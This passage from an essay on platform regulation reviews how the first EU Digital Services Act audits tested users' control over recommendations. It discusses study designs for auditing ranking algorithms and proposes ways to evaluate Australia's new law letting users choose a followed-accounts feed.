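Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined four of the first audit reports under Article 37, about 180 pages covering YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors followed a standard derived from financial auditing. They inspected documents and settings, interviewed managers and observed procedures. These methods suit an accounting system better than a ranking algorithm that keeps learning.

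All four platforms had to give users control over recommendations under Article 27(3), but the auditors tested this differently:

| Platform | Auditor | What the auditor reported |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Changing the options changed the recommendations |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | The control existed and was easy to reach |
| TikTok | KPMG | Too little evidence to tell whether the options worked throughout the period |

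Solarova and colleagues criticise the auditors for overlooking how people experience these controls. YouTube's auditors went beyond the interface and compared recommendations, but didn't report how much the recommendations changed. None of the audits tested whether users could understand the controls or notice a difference.

This omission could matter a great deal. If 60% of users can find a control and half of those can correctly say what it does, only 30% of users could use it knowingly, but an auditor who inspects only the screen will pass the platform. Asking a few hundred people to find the control, predict its effect and then look at the new feed would reveal the problem.

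The review also found that TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditors admitted they couldn't test something, while other platforms got positive conclusions despite similar difficulties. If regulators take those conclusions at face value, a less candid audit will make a platform look better.

These criticisms apply to the published versions of the reports. Confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests, and later audits may have improved on the first round.

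Solarova and colleagues, who work at KInIT, propose adding automated audits like those their institute runs. These would cover weeks of use and rely less on the platform's own description. This would fix the weakness in the algorithm audit, but automated accounts can't show whether a control makes sense to people, so the proposal still leaves out the people whose absence the review criticises.

Their example of such an audit also has a statistical flaw. The auditor compares the personalised advertising shown to accounts of minors and adults, and concludes that the platform is profiling minors unless minors get significantly less of it. If minors got 10% and adults 30%, but the study had too few accounts for the difference to be significant, the auditor would still conclude that the platform was profiling minors. KInIT's audit of TikTok's advertising used a better comparison, between teenagers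 of the same age with different interests.

### Matching study designs to the law

Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025), in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*, offer a guide for choosing a method. Several of them work at the European Commission's research centre, though the guide isn't an official position. They sort studies by purpose and match each type to the DSA articles it can help with:

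| Study design | Purpose | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-uncovering | Find unknown problems, often after users or journalists notice something odd | 34, 35 |
| Reverse engineering | Vary the inputs to learn how the system works | 26(3), 27, 28(2), 38 |
| Interface design | Examine how buttons, prompts and layout affect behaviour | 34, 35 |
| Risk-measuring | Estimate how much the system contributes to a known risk | 34, 35 |

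The designs build on each other. Users of the travel site Booking.com noticed that it inflated low review scores, and tested this by submitting different scores. Researchers could then use reverse engineering to establish how the scoring worked, and a risk-measuring study to estimate how far it misled customers.

In an interface study of YouTube comments, Munn and colleagues observed that a downvote didn't cancel an upvote and that the comments with the most engagement appeared first. They concluded that this design rewards provocation. Their expert judgement is reasonable, but measuring the size of the effect would require a later study that changes the order of comments for some readers.

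The guide's table matches Article 27 only to reverse engineering, which can test whether a platform's stated criteria are the real ones. An interface study is needed to test whether people can find and understand the control. An auditor who followed only the table could therefore repeat the omission that Solarova and colleagues criticise. Panigutti and colleagues do encourage combining designs, and an Article 27 audit needs at least reverse engineering and an interface study.

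### Australia's choice of default feed

Australia will soon provide an unusually good test case. In September 2026, the government published a draft law with a plan called "My Feed, My Way". Platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose between a default feed with personalised recommendations and a feed from the friends and creators they follow (Prime Minister of Australia, *My feed, My Way*, 2026).

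Parliament passed the law on 25 November (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). The requirement to offer the choice is not yet in force. *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (GeekRadar, 2026) describes a 12-month transition for the broader law and a consultation on which services must offer the choice and how the controls should work. The maximum penalty for breaching the law's main duty is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

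The government's announcement specifies whose posts appear, but not their order, so a platform might still rank posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement. Some coverage has called the change a move to time-ordered feeds, including Hutchinson's *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (2026), which refers to "chronological defaults". The September draft of the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) left the details of such tools to the minister.

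An algorithm audit could test whether choosing a followed-accounts feed stops a platform from personalising the order of posts, and whether that choice lasts. Researchers could set up twin accounts that follow the same people, choose the followed-accounts feed on both, and use one to watch a lot of football. If football posts then ranked higher in that account's feed by more than the usual difference between twins, the platform would still be personalising the order. Researchers could also close and reopen the app every day on both accounts to check that the choice lasts.

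A user audit is harder because people will choose their own feeds, and those who leave the recommendations may differ from those who stay, as the two groups of X users did. Researchers could address this by paying a random half of their participants to choose the followed-accounts feed. If 25% chose it without payment and 75% with it, and the paid group ended up on average 1 point warmer towards the other party than the unpaid group, the effect on those persuaded by the payment would be 2 points.

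That would measure the effect of the feed, but the effect of the law also depends on how many people choose the feed. If a quarter do and each becomes 2 points warmer, the average effect on all users is 0.5 points. To measure the law's effect directly, platforms could send the notifications to users in random order over several months, and researchers could compare people who had received one with people still waiting. The government would probably have to require this in its rules.

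The announcement also left open which feed people get if they ignore the notification. Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, reports that most experts would have preferred recommendations to be off unless users asked for them. If many people ignore the notification, the default could affect more feeds than users' deliberate choices do.

Hostility between parties may not be the fairest measure of success. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) notes that the draft focused on harmful content and conduct and gave little sign of covering risks to democracy or elections, which the DSA covers. Evaluators should therefore also record how much harmful content people see, whether they feel more in control, and whether they keep the feed they chose.

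Australia could also provide evidence on the effect of first exposure to a ranked feed, which the experiments on X and Facebook left open. Since December 2025, Australian law has barred children under 16 from having accounts on the main social media platforms. Some will have had accounts anyway, but many 16-year-olds will soon open their first account and choose a feed immediately. Researchers could encourage a random half of them to start with followed accounts only, which would test the effect without needing a platform to assign feeds. To have a baseline for existing users, researchers need to start recording feeds and attitudes before the new rules take effect.
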